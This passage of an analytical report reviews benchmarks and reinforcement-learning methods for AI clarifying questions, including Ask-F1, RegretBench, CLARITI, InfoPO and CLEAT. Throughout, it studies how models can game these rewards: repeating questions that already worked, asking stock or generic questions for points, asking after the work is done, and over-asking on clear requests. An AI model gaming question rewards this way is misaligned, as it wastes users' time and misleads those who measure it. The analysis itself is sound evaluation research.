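A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions in a task with five blockers and hits four of them. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. The score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would have been 44%. (The coding scores in the table are slightly lower than the formula gives for the averages beside them, probably because the researchers scored each task and then averaged.)

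How strongly does this discourage a needless question? Suppose an agent asks n questions in a task with b blockers and hits h of them, once each. Then P is h/n, R is h/b, and the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2h / (n + b)

One more question raises the expected score if its chance of hitting a new blocker is greater than h / (n + b), which is half the current score. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 40% should therefore ask anything with more than a 20% chance of a hit, and an agent that hasn't hit anything yet should ask anything with any chance at all. This threshold depends on how well the agent has done so far, not on the burden on the person who answers, and it is lowest for the agents that ask worst. The score can therefore reward formulaic questions. For the agent at 40%, a stock question about the cutoff for whatever adjective appears in the request would only need to hit a new blocker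 in more than one database task in five.

A more serious weakness of the printed formula is that it counts a question as a hit if it is relevant to at least one blocker, even if the agent already has the answer. An agent that asks 20 questions in a task with five blockers and hits four of them has 20% precision, 80% recall and a score of 32%. If it then asks 20 more questions, all rewordings of one that already worked, 24 of its 40 questions are relevant. Precision rises to 60%, recall stays at 80%, and the score more than doubles to 69%, even though the extra questions gave the agent no new information.

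Counting only the first hit on each blocker would fix this. The same 40 questions would then score 2 × 4 / 45, or 18%. When Elfeki and colleagues trained a model to ask questions using reinforcement learning, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for a question about a blocker the model had already resolved, but the evaluation formula has no such penalty. The scoring code may still remove repeats before counting, and anyone who trains on the benchmark or ranks models with it should check.

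Ask-F1 can also rank models differently from task success. On the coding tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks. GPT-5.4-Pro's questions were twice as likely to address a real blocker, but it asked so few that it solved only 2% of the tasks. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, even though missing one blocker ruins the result, while a wasted question takes up a minute of a colleague's time.

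Counting hits works best when each gap has its own separate answer. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues study gaps that matter only in combination. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems from logic, arithmetic, gene regulation, medicine and the game 20 Questions. In most of them, fixed rules connect a set of variables, and the model asks for the values it needs to find a target. In one arithmetic problem, the target is 3C − F − 25, and the model needs both C and F to calculate it. The minimal sufficient set is the smallest set of variables that always determines the target. A model should stop asking once the target has only one possible value.

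This makes it possible to identify needless questions exactly, because any question asked after the answers have settled the target is needless. The design also limits the credit for guessing. On MediQ, an older medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters got about 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone, so its final accuracy was weak evidence of how good its questions were. MT-InfoSeek reuses the same opening information with different hidden answers, so a model that always guesses the most likely answer will often be wrong.

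Models in these tests usually detected that information was missing, but they underestimated how much and stopped asking too early. In the clinical problems, an earlier finding determines what is relevant next, and models that collected all the right facts in the wrong order were less accurate, which is evidence against a fixed intake list. A model could still reach a sufficient set by asking for everything, so this kind of scoring needs to limit or penalize questions. The exact definition also does not apply to values, because no list of them can be proven complete.

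### Scoring the whole conversation

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, charge for the conversation directly. Their benchmark, RegretBench, contains 6,664 ambiguous requests. Most are factual questions, such as where Fort Amsterdam is (more than one fort has that name), and 377 are product searches. Each request comes with a hidden list of possible meanings and the variables that separate them, such as country or year. The tested model asks in its own words, up to five times. Software matches each question to one of the variables or marks it as unsupported, and a simulated user replies according to the meaning it holds. The score is

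reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The cost term is a fixed rate multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model produces. A model loses reward for asking unsupported questions, continuing to ask after the meaning is clear, or using up its turns without answering. Repeating a question that already worked lowers the reward here, although the printed Ask-F1 formula rewards it.

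Because some requests are harder than others, Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a reference planner. This is an algorithm that chooses among the registered questions under the same costs and the same limit on turns. Regret is the planner's reward minus the model's. Normalized regret divides this by how much asking could have gained:

normalized regret = (R_planner − R_model) / (R_planner − R_immediate)

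R_immediate is the reward for the best strategy of answering at once. A model that scores 0 does as well as the planner. A score of 1 means the model did no better than if it had never asked, and a score above 1 means the conversation made things worse. The score exposes formulaic questions well because a model whose questions never help cannot score below 1. But the divisor is tiny when asking questions could add little reward, so small mistakes on those items can dominate an average.

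K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, but their rewards were −4.24 and 0.66. K2-Think V2 asked 4.1 questions per request and lost 0.48 to penalties, while GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 and lost 0.02. Most of K2-Think V2's loss came from token cost, at 4.58. Without token cost, the two rewards would be roughly 0.27 and 0.77, so K2-Think V2 would still be clearly worse, but by 0.5 instead of 4.9.

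K2-Think V2 is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it replies, so a charge on tokens can penalize it for thinking as well as for asking questions. The charge may also treat models differently. Ta and colleagues ran three other models with and without reasoning, and all three were charged slightly less with it, which would be odd if the benchmark counted all their reasoning. Tokens are also a poor measure of the burden on the user, who doesn't have to read a model's private reasoning but may find a five-word question about a painful subject hard to answer.

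Penalizing tokens also favors short stock questions. "Which country?" incurs almost no penalty, and it suits many of the requests because the designers kept those that a brief clarification could resolve. It is often the right question, so the habit of asking it by default is hard to detect from the score.

The penalties also apply when the user is unsure, goes off topic or gives a contradictory reply, and this flaw matters more when the questions are about values. In a comparison of simulated users, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 with cooperative users to 0.43 with vague ones and 0.40 with contradictory ones, while its questions per request rose from 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.3. Llama 4 Maverick's reward fell less, from 0.56 to 0.53 and 0.49, and its success rate barely changed. It is useful to know which models cope with vague people. But a question about residential care that gets the reply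 "I don't know, I've never thought about it" may be the best one in the conversation, and this rule would penalize the model for asking it.

The product searches are the part of RegretBench closest to personal preferences, and all three models tested did poorly on them. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest normalized regret, at 0.99, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash at 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast at 2.01. On average, none did noticeably better than if it had recommended a product immediately. Either the questions were bad or the penalty for asking was too high, but the score alone doesn't show which.

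### Setting the price of a question

Too high a penalty for asking trains models not to ask useful questions. In the care example, the question about keeping a routine or having someone close by raised expected utility from 6 to 8.5. With a penalty of 3 per question, asking would score 5.5, less than the 6 for not asking, and a model trained on that score would learn to arrange carers at home for everyone. Half of those people would have been 5 points better off in a residential home.

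The published RegretBench averages show the same effect. The table below takes each model's success rate on the factual questions and subtracts a fixed amount for each question the model asks, leaving out tokens and penalties. With a deduction of 0.1, ten questions cancel out one correct answer.

| Model | Questions per request | Free | Price 0.1 | Price 0.2 | Price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
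| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 0.74 | 0.34 | −0.07 | −0.89 |
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With no penalty for questions, Llama 4 Scout scores level with GPT-4.1 despite asking almost twice as many. With a penalty of 0.1, K2-Think V2 falls below K2-V2, which almost never asks any. With a penalty of 0.4, K2-V2 scores highest of the five models, although it gets most of the requests wrong.

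The right penalty for a question also depends on the stakes, and Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when a mistake would be serious. Suppose a person says yes to a confirmation 99% of the time, and the burden of answering is 0.5. Asking is worthwhile only if the mistake it would prevent does more than 50 units of harm. A restaurant booking probably falls below that threshold, while selling someone's house to pay for their care is well above it. RegretBench cannot distinguish between these cases because every success is worth 1. A benchmark about values would need to state what is at stake in each item, in the same units as the penalty. It might also need different penalties for different questions, since dying alone is harder to talk about than a budget.

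The value of information also depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in their work, whether or not they had asked for it, in more than 6,000 runs across 84 incomplete tasks. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at the 30% mark, and 39% at the 70% mark, about the same as the 40% for agents that never learned it. When the missing information was which data to use, success fell more gradually, from 46% at the earliest point to 36% at halfway, compared with 33% for agents that never got it.

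Late clarification did less harm on coding tasks, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded on 71%, compared with 46% if they never learned it. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the detailed results do not support this as a general rule. The clearest case of harm is on the tool-use tasks, where success fell to 25% when agents received information about data at the 90% mark. Many of these figures rest on about 20 or 30 combinations of model and task.

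A score based on the final result automatically accounts for timing, because a late answer improves the result less. A score that counts hits, such as Ask-F1, ignores timing and gives full credit for a question asked on an agent's last step, after the agent has built everything on a guess. A model trained only on Ask-F1 could do the work first and ask its questions afterwards.

Since no single penalty per question suits every user and task, benchmarks should publish scores at several, from zero up to one high enough that the silent model wins. None of these studies tested this proposal. If models are not told the penalty, the additional scores take almost no extra work, because they can all be calculated from the success rate and the average number of questions, as in the table above.

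Telling the model the penalty per question before each conversation would be more informative. A model that weighs its questions should drop the least useful ones as the penalty rises, so its success rate should fall slowly at first. One that asks out of habit will ask as many at 0.4 as at 0.1. Developers could still train a model to ask four stock questions when the penalty is low and one when it is high, so the benchmark should also record which questions the model drops.

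A single score makes models easier to compare and rank. If a benchmark instead reports scores at several penalties per question, each developer can advertise the score that most flatters its model. Averaging over a range of penalties fixed in advance would prevent this, but the result would still depend on the range the designers choose. If a model behaves the same way whatever the penalty, its average score is its score at the average penalty. A sensible compromise is to rank models at one penalty and publish the full curve of scores across penalties beside the ranking.

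That single penalty should be based on how the people who answer the questions react to them. Researchers running live tests can record when participants skip a question or abandon the conversation, and ask them afterwards which questions were worth their time.

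## How training on question rewards produces formulaic questions

A scoring rule has much more influence once developers train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the words in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Any question that raises the score becomes more common, even if the answer is useless. Experiments on this effect cover software, databases, customer service, travel planning and image generation. They show how the problem can arise with questions about values, but they don't measure how often it does.

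### Why stock questions are easier to learn

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 100 database tasks, with eight attempts at each. In 80 of the 800 attempts, the model asks the stock question "What date range should I use?", which finds a gap 30% of the time. In 16 attempts, it inspects the tables, notices something odd about the request and asks about that, which finds a gap 70% of the time. The tailored questions are more than twice as likely to succeed, but the stock question succeeds 24 times and the tailored ones only about 11 times.

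All 24 of those successes strengthen the same sentence, which the model can produce on any task without looking at the data. The 11 successful tailored questions are all worded differently, and strengthening a question about restaurant ratings doesn't help with a request about school districts. They share a procedure of inspecting the data, comparing it with the request and noticing what doesn't fit. The update has to strengthen that procedure through many intermediate steps, and the reward doesn't indicate which of them helped.

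The stock question therefore improves sooner, and the model tries it more often. Tailored questions can still catch up because each receives more reward on average, but some training methods make this harder. Most of the studies below adapt GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Once every attempt contains the same stock question, the comparison can no longer show whether that question helps.

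GRPO learns nothing from a task when all of the model's attempts receive the same score, whatever it is. Such ties are common. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InfoPO* that, early in training, they occurred in 31–42% of cases on two benchmarks of conversation and coding, and in 76–81% on long customer-service tasks.

### What a guess earns under HiL-Bench's reward

The stock question in the example also failed 56 times. Whether those failures outweigh its successes depends on how much the reward deducts for a miss. Trinh and colleagues published the figures for a model they trained on HiL-Bench. The model earns 0.3 for a question that finds a new blocker and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a question about a resolved blocker. At the end of the task, it also receives the share of blockers it found, from 0 to 1.

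If a question has probability p of finding a new blocker, the first part of the reward is worth, on average,

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1

This is positive when p is above 25%. In a task with four blockers, each new one also adds a quarter to the final share, so the expected reward is

(0.3 + 0.25)p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.65p − 0.1

Asking the question now raises the expected reward whenever p is above 14% on tasks with three blockers, or 17% on tasks with five. A question that misses four times out of five therefore still raises the expected reward on every task in the benchmark.

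A model that finds all four blockers with twelve questions receives 4 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4, while a model that asks one precise question and stops receives 0.55. Scoring the first model higher makes sense for HiL-Bench, where missing a single blocker ruins the task, but the penalty for wasted questions would be far too small for a benchmark about values, where a person would have to answer all eight of them.

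The training reward's break-even point also stays the same however well the model is doing, whereas under Ask-F1 it is half the model's current score. When a model is at 60%, a question needs a 30% chance of a hit to break even on Ask-F1, but training still rewards any question with a chance above 15%. Training can therefore teach a model to ask questions that lower its benchmark score.

Whether a stock question can reach 15% depends on the tasks. HiL-Bench makes this difficult because its judge rejects broad questions and most gaps appear only during the work. But 45% of the blockers in its database tasks are missing values and another 41% are ambiguous requests, so a template such as "How exactly should I define this term?", with a word from the request filled in, may well reach 15%.

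### Four checks on each question

Formulaic questions can appear before reinforcement learning begins. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to read an incomplete software bug report and write all its questions at once. A simulated user answered them from the full report, and a separate coding agent then attempted the fix. They began with supervised training on 3,000 pairs of reports and questions. After this stage, the model often asked about details the report already gave, and it used generic templates instead of adapting to the issue.

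They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 more reports to correct both faults, and called the result CLARITI. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, scored the questions in four stages, and the reward was the average score.

| Stage | What it scores | The failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Share of questions the incomplete report does not already answer | Asking for the exit code when the report gives it |
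| Diversity | Share of questions unlike others in the same set or in recent sets | Reusing broad requests for version numbers or steps to reproduce the bug |
| Answerability | Share of questions the full report can answer | Asking about internal processes that a user cannot observe |
| Task relevance | Average weight of the kinds of information requested | Asking for details that are often missing but rarely help |

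A set of questions that fails one stage scores zero on all later stages. The order matters because any question about a fact in the full report can be answered from it, even if the incomplete version also contains that fact. Without the redundancy check, a model could earn a perfect answerability score by asking only about facts it had already been given.

The final test used 250 reports from software projects that were not in the training data.

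| Questioner | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | | |
| After supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| CLARITI without answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 |
| CLARITI without relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 |
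| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | | |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three bugs, so the two were about equally successful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, which is a good result for a small model. Even so, the full report contained answers to only 37% of CLARITI's questions, or about one per report.

The ratings of individual questions did not predict success well. After supervised training alone, the model scored about as well as GPT-5 on answerability and relevance, but its results were barely better than asking no questions at all. This may be partly because it asked only 1.5 questions per report.

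Removing the answerability stage had the clearest measured effect, with 31 of the 250 fixes lost. Relevance stayed high, so the model had learned to ask about important topics in ways that users often could not answer. The agent still did slightly better with these questions than with none, so the result shows only that they didn't help much. It doesn't support the conclusion by Vijayvargiya and colleagues that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent's work. Removing the relevance stage led to 12 fewer fixes, a difference small enough that chance could explain much of it.

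The researchers removed only these two stages. They write that the redundancy and diversity checks are also essential, and that training without the diversity check ends in template collapse, where the model asks much the same questions for every report. This is plausible and fits what they saw after supervised training, but they describe the collapse without measuring it. Diversity scores rose during training, but the scoring method may explain part of the rise, because any set of questions that failed the redundancy check scored zero. A direct measurement would test how much the questions still depend on the report, as the RAGEN-2 project does for AI agents.

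The diversity check can also miss repetition, because the judge compares each new set of questions with only the last two stored sets. A model that rotated among ten templates would seldom repeat itself in sets that close together.

The relevance stage may encourage the model to ask about error messages out of habit, because such questions get the highest weight on every report. CLARITI devoted 26% of its questions to errors, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On a report about stray spaces in a PDF, it asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a reproducible example that used the feature in question, and the relevant software versions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues present these requests as adapted to the issue. The second is, but a support desk could make the other two about almost any display bug. (The paper prints shortened versions, so the originals may have been more specific.)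 All three are reasonable because the user could answer them, but they are weak evidence that the model had stopped using templates.

The case for the relevance stage also depends on the claim that the details most often missing are not the ones that help most, but the paper reports the evidence for this inconsistently. In its text, 65% of a sample of incomplete reports left out the expected behavior and 33% left out error information, while its table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most helpful detail, which removes most of the mismatch the claim describes.

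### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Another approach avoids judging the question and looks at what the model does with the reply. In InfoPO, the method that Kong and colleagues developed, the model asks a question, receives a reply and takes its next action, which may be another message or a database lookup. The program then calculates how likely that same action would have been if the reply had been "No information found." The reward for the question is

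r = (1/L) Σ [log π(y_k | history, reply) − log π(y_k | history, placeholder)]

Here y_1 to y_L are the tokens of the next action, and π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If the reply made no difference to the next action, the reward is zero.

Kong and colleagues prove that this reward equals, on average, the mutual information between the reply and the next action. The proof compares the model's behavior after one reply with its average behavior over all possible replies. The experiments use a fixed placeholder instead of that average, so the equality is only approximate there.

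A reply can change the next action without improving the decision. In the care example, the assistant might ask whether the older person minds having paid strangers around, and then write, "Since you'd rather not have strangers in the house..." The assistant is likely to write that sentence after the reply but would be unlikely to write it otherwise, so the question earns a high reward even if carers at home remain the best plan. "Tell me more about yourself" could earn even more, because a long reply gives the assistant more to repeat.

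InfoPO limits this risk by adding a reward for completing the task. A "variance gate" multiplies the information reward by

β / (1 + e^(s/T))

where s is the standard deviation of the task scores across attempts at the same task, and β and T are constants. When all the attempts tie, the weight is β/2, so the information reward gives the model something to learn from. The weight falls as the task scores spread out.

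To check whether the model was exploiting the information reward, Kong and colleagues looked at the 10% of turns that scored highest on it. They called a question targeted if it asked for a specific item, such as a customer ID or reservation code, and generic if it was an opener such as "Could you tell me more?"

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
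| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

Without the gate, generic openers earned more than targeted questions on average, and conversations grew longer. For a model built on Qwen3-4B, the average score across all the benchmarks also fell from 0.481 to 0.425. When the researchers removed the reward for completing the task, leaving only the reward for information, the average score fell to 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326.

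These diagnostics are good evidence that the full method favors specific questions over vague ones, but not that it favors questions suited to the case. "What is your order number?" counts as targeted even if the model asks it of every customer, and in customer service it is often the right opening. As training went on, the information reward also became concentrated in the first few turns. Kong and colleagues interpret this as learning to clarify before acting, but a fixed opening script could produce the same pattern.

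### When training improves questions

The training run on HiL-Bench is the strongest evidence that a generous reward does not have to lead to useless questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, with separate runs for databases and software. Precision and recall both improved on the test tasks. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, according to *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary for Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark.

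The model also completed more tasks, although the reward gave it no credit for doing so. Its questions obtained information it could use, which counts against the idea that it had merely found a way to collect points. But a HiL-Bench task can succeed only if every blocker is resolved, so finding more blockers would help whether the model used judgment or followed a routine.

Trinh and colleagues put more weight on transfer between domains. A model trained only on databases also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than within a domain. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than learning domain-specific rules.

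The transfer makes it unlikely that database-specific tricks explain all of the gain. It doesn't rule out a routine that works throughout HiL-Bench, because both domains use the same answering tool, judge and fixed reply to a question that misses. Every task also has three to five blockers of the same three types, planted under the same rules. A model could learn to ask for one exact value at a time, because the judge accepts that form, and to keep asking until it has about four useful replies. Both habits would raise its score in either domain.

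Part of such a routine would be worth learning, because asking for one exact value is also good practice with a real colleague, but counting replies is not, and it would fail on a task with one gap or none. A stronger test of transfer would change the conditions as well as the subject. For example, it could use a person who answers freely and vary the number of gaps from zero to ten. If the gains persisted, they would be much less likely to come from a routine fitted to HiL-Bench.

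### A trained questioner with real people

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested a trained questioner on people instead of a simulated user. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an image request. During training, Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, so a question earned nothing unless the answer helped recover one.

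In simulation, training raised the share of details recovered from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. When the models couldn't ask questions, the trained version recovered 14% and the untrained version 15%. The improvement therefore came from the conversation rather than better guessing.

The researchers then recruited 76 people for 456 rounds. Each person saw a target photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. Half the rounds used the trained model and half the untrained one.

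| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Gain in image similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in text similarity to the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

Conversations with the trained model produced about twice the improvement with fewer questions. Its questions were about 21 words longer after statistical adjustment, and people wrote longer answers. They still finished sooner, but some may have stopped early because the long questions were tiring. The study did not measure how much effort the conversations took.

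The questions became more formulaic after training. Pranav M R and colleagues had a language model summarize how the trained and untrained models' questions differed. According to the summary, the trained model more often opened with "What specific details should be included", followed by the background, the buildings or the visual style. The untrained model asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?" and more yes-or-no questions. The summary gives themes and examples but doesn't count how often each wording occurred.

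A question can have stock wording and still be useful. A person looking at the photograph knows which details the request left out, and a broad question lets them choose what to mention, whereas the untrained model had to guess that the lanterns mattered. Many of the answers clearly reduced uncertainty that mattered, so the questions that drew them were not formulaic. Broad questions might work less well for learning about values, because a person who has never thought about residential care has no formed view to report.

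The simulated user may have encouraged the broad wording. It was told to reveal one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions, but in an audit of the trained model's conversations, 31% of the simulated user's answers contained two or more hidden details. The model's questions had named the specific property for only 18% of the details revealed, and just the topic, such as the background, for another 81%. Asking about a whole topic therefore worked well during training. The audit didn't include the untrained model, so it can't show how much training increased the use of this strategy.

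The study also doesn't compare the trained model with a fixed list of questions about the foreground, background, colors and style, which is the comparison that would matter most here. It compares the model only with the same model without training. If the list had done equally well, the model would have learned a good questionnaire instead of learning to choose questions for each person.

Training with a simulated user who could stop answering at any point didn't obviously teach the model to ask its best questions first. In tests with impatient simulated users, the model trained this way recovered 66% of the hidden details, compared with 69% for the version trained with a patient user.

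### Paying only for a better outcome

A model that succeeds in a conversation might have succeeded without asking its questions. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers can't help, but asking when they have to arrive can settle the choice. A reward for information could credit both questions, and a reward for success could credit either one if the agent happened to book the right flight.

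CLEAT compares asking with not asking. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, it runs several continuations in which the agent asks a particular question and several in which it simply carries on. The training value of the question is

value = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

The agent can still ask other questions later, so the difference measures what this particular question adds. A stock question whose answer never changes the result has an expected value of zero, or less if the benchmark deducts points for asking. This measure is close to the value of information, but it depends on how well the agent uses the answer, so a question that would help an ideal decision-maker has no value if the agent ignores the reply.

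The value of a question can also change during training. As an agent gets better at guessing what travelers want, a question that once prevented mistakes may become an unnecessary habit. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring how useful questions are and uses the results to update a separate program that predicts which ones are worth asking. Updating this predictor throughout training gave better average results than freezing it in all six comparisons.

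With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, which covered travel planning, customer service, puzzles and incomplete requests. Its largest reported lead over the best competing method was 13.2 percentage points, on travel planning, the setting closest to personal preferences. Higher scores alone do not show that the questions became less routine. The predictor could still learn that asking about budgets helps on average and recommend it in conversations where it doesn't help. The design does limit one kind of drift, because the predictor chooses from a prepared list of topics and a fixed component writes the question. The wording of those questions therefore cannot change to earn a higher score from a judge.

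This comparison requires many extra runs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected task success as a reward for CLARITI because each set of questions would have required a full run of the coding agent, up to 30 steps long. CLEAT needs at least four continuations at each point it evaluates, and Huang and colleagues assume a simulator that can restart from the same moment with the same hidden goal. Researchers can restart a simulated traveler this way, but they can't return a real person who has answered a question about dying alone to the moment before it was asked.

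## Control items on which nothing needs to be asked

CLEAT detects a useless question by rerunning the conversation without it. Including control items, which are requests that need no question, takes less work. A model that asks questions on most of these items is asking out of habit. The studies below cover everyday advice, factual questions, phone tasks, office work and data analysis. None has control items for questions about a person's values, so this report uses the care example instead.

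### Why incomplete requests are not enough

Every HiL-Bench task contains three to five blockers, so a model is never given a task that it should finish without asking. The clarification part of *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. Its 500 everyday requests, written by GPT-4.1, all leave out something crucial. In one, a traveler with a downtown hotel and a budget of $100 a day asks where to eat authentic local food but doesn't name the city.

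A grading model, o3, starts each reply at 10 points. It deducts all 10 if the reply asks no question, 4 if the question misses the most important gap, 3 if it is confusing, and 2 if it doesn't explain why the information is needed. An off-target question therefore still scores 6 if it is clear and explained, and a question with all three faults scores 1. The rubric has no deduction for extra questions.

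A model that answered every request with a clear but misdirected question would score 60%. The 25 models averaged 24.2%, and the four strongest recent ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored just above 60%, at 62.2%, to 81.4%. Sturgeon and colleagues call their benchmark a diagnostic and warn developers not to optimize for its scores, which is good advice given this rubric.

Across nine newer models, clarification scores were 12.9 points higher on average when the system prompt told the model to support the user's autonomy than when it told the model to avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. Without control items, nobody can tell whether the autonomy prompt improved the models' judgment or just made them ask more questions.

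### Two models compared

Suppose model X asks a question on 90% of ambiguous requests and 80% of clear ones, while model Y asks on 60% and 5%. A benchmark made only of ambiguous requests would rank X first. The difference between a model's two rates measures how much its asking depends on whether the request is ambiguous. That difference is 10 points for X, 55 for Y, and 0 for a model that asks at random.

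How X would behave in practice depends on how many real requests need a question. The table assumes one in ten.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Needed questions asked | 90 | 60 |
| Needed questions missed | 10 | 40 |
| Needless questions asked | 720 | 45 |
| Share of questions that were needed | 11% | 57% |

X could still be the better choice where mistakes are serious. It asks 30 more needed questions than Y and 675 more needless ones, so it is better if missing a needed question does more than 22.5 times as much harm as asking a needless one. If half of all requests needed a question, the threshold would be only 2.5. Benchmarks should publish both how often a model asks when a question is needed and how often it asks when none is, so that developers can apply these rates to the mix of requests they see.

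A needless question may do other harm besides wasting the user's time. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared how people responded to a faulty paragraph from a model that had asked them clarifying questions and from one that hadn't. People agreed with the paragraph in 66% of cases after questions and 57% without them, and reported the error in 30% of cases after questions and 38% without them. The questions may have made the model seem more careful than it was. But the study compared asking questions with asking none, so it can't show whether needless questions have a worse effect than needed ones.

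Training has already produced something like model X. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model with their AskBench rewards, then tested it on IN3, an older public set of vague and clear tasks. The model asked questions on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7% before training, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. A second version, trained to correct users' false claims, asked on 100% of the vague tasks and answered 50% of the clear ones directly. The difference between the asking rates on vague and clear tasks therefore fell from 65 percentage points to 57 for the first version and 50 for the second, although a test on vague tasks alone would show a large improvement.

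This is weak evidence about the size of the effect because the sample seems small. The published rates are all multiples of 1/17 for vague tasks and 1/8 for clear ones, which suggests there were 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. The drop to 62.5% would then come from three of the eight clear tasks.

### A complete twin for each request

The simplest control is the same request with the missing detail restored. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked with and without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

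The models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined to answer, on 33.7% of the reduced questions, and they answered 98.3% of the complete ones. They asked too rarely but almost never needlessly, which is the opposite of model X's fault. When they guessed at a reduced question, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% when they answered complete questions. Only 5.7% of the guesses mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

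The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking. Both the "complete" and "reduced" labels also had faults. Nine of the 12 prompts labeled complete that got no answer came from exam questions that referred to answer options the model couldn't see, so they were incomplete. Some reduced questions still pointed strongly to one answer, so a model could reasonably answer them without asking.

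Two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study agreed on 92.5% of correctness labels in a shared sample, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own rubric. Sadi and colleagues found the error in an audit and changed 247 labels. A benchmark scored this way would reward guessing, and checking whether its raters agreed would not expose the error.

Whether models could ask more often without turning into model X depends on how well they recognize a clear request. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a public set of factual questions. Most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge ambiguity, but when told simply to answer, even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of them.

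Su and Cardie conclude that training should reward models for revealing the uncertainty they already have. But most of the models were noticeably worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, and often called clear questions ambiguous. Training them to act on those judgments would therefore produce many needless questions as well as useful ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying roughly 90% of clear questions but no more than 27% of ambiguous ones.

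The two studies' clarification rates, a third and a twentieth, probably differ as much because of the questions as because of the models. The phrase "this chief" obviously refers to somebody unnamed, but "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" looks complete unless the reader knows that the American and British dates differ. A benchmark whose ambiguous items are all obviously missing information would make models look better at noticing gaps than they are.

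### Details in the user's history

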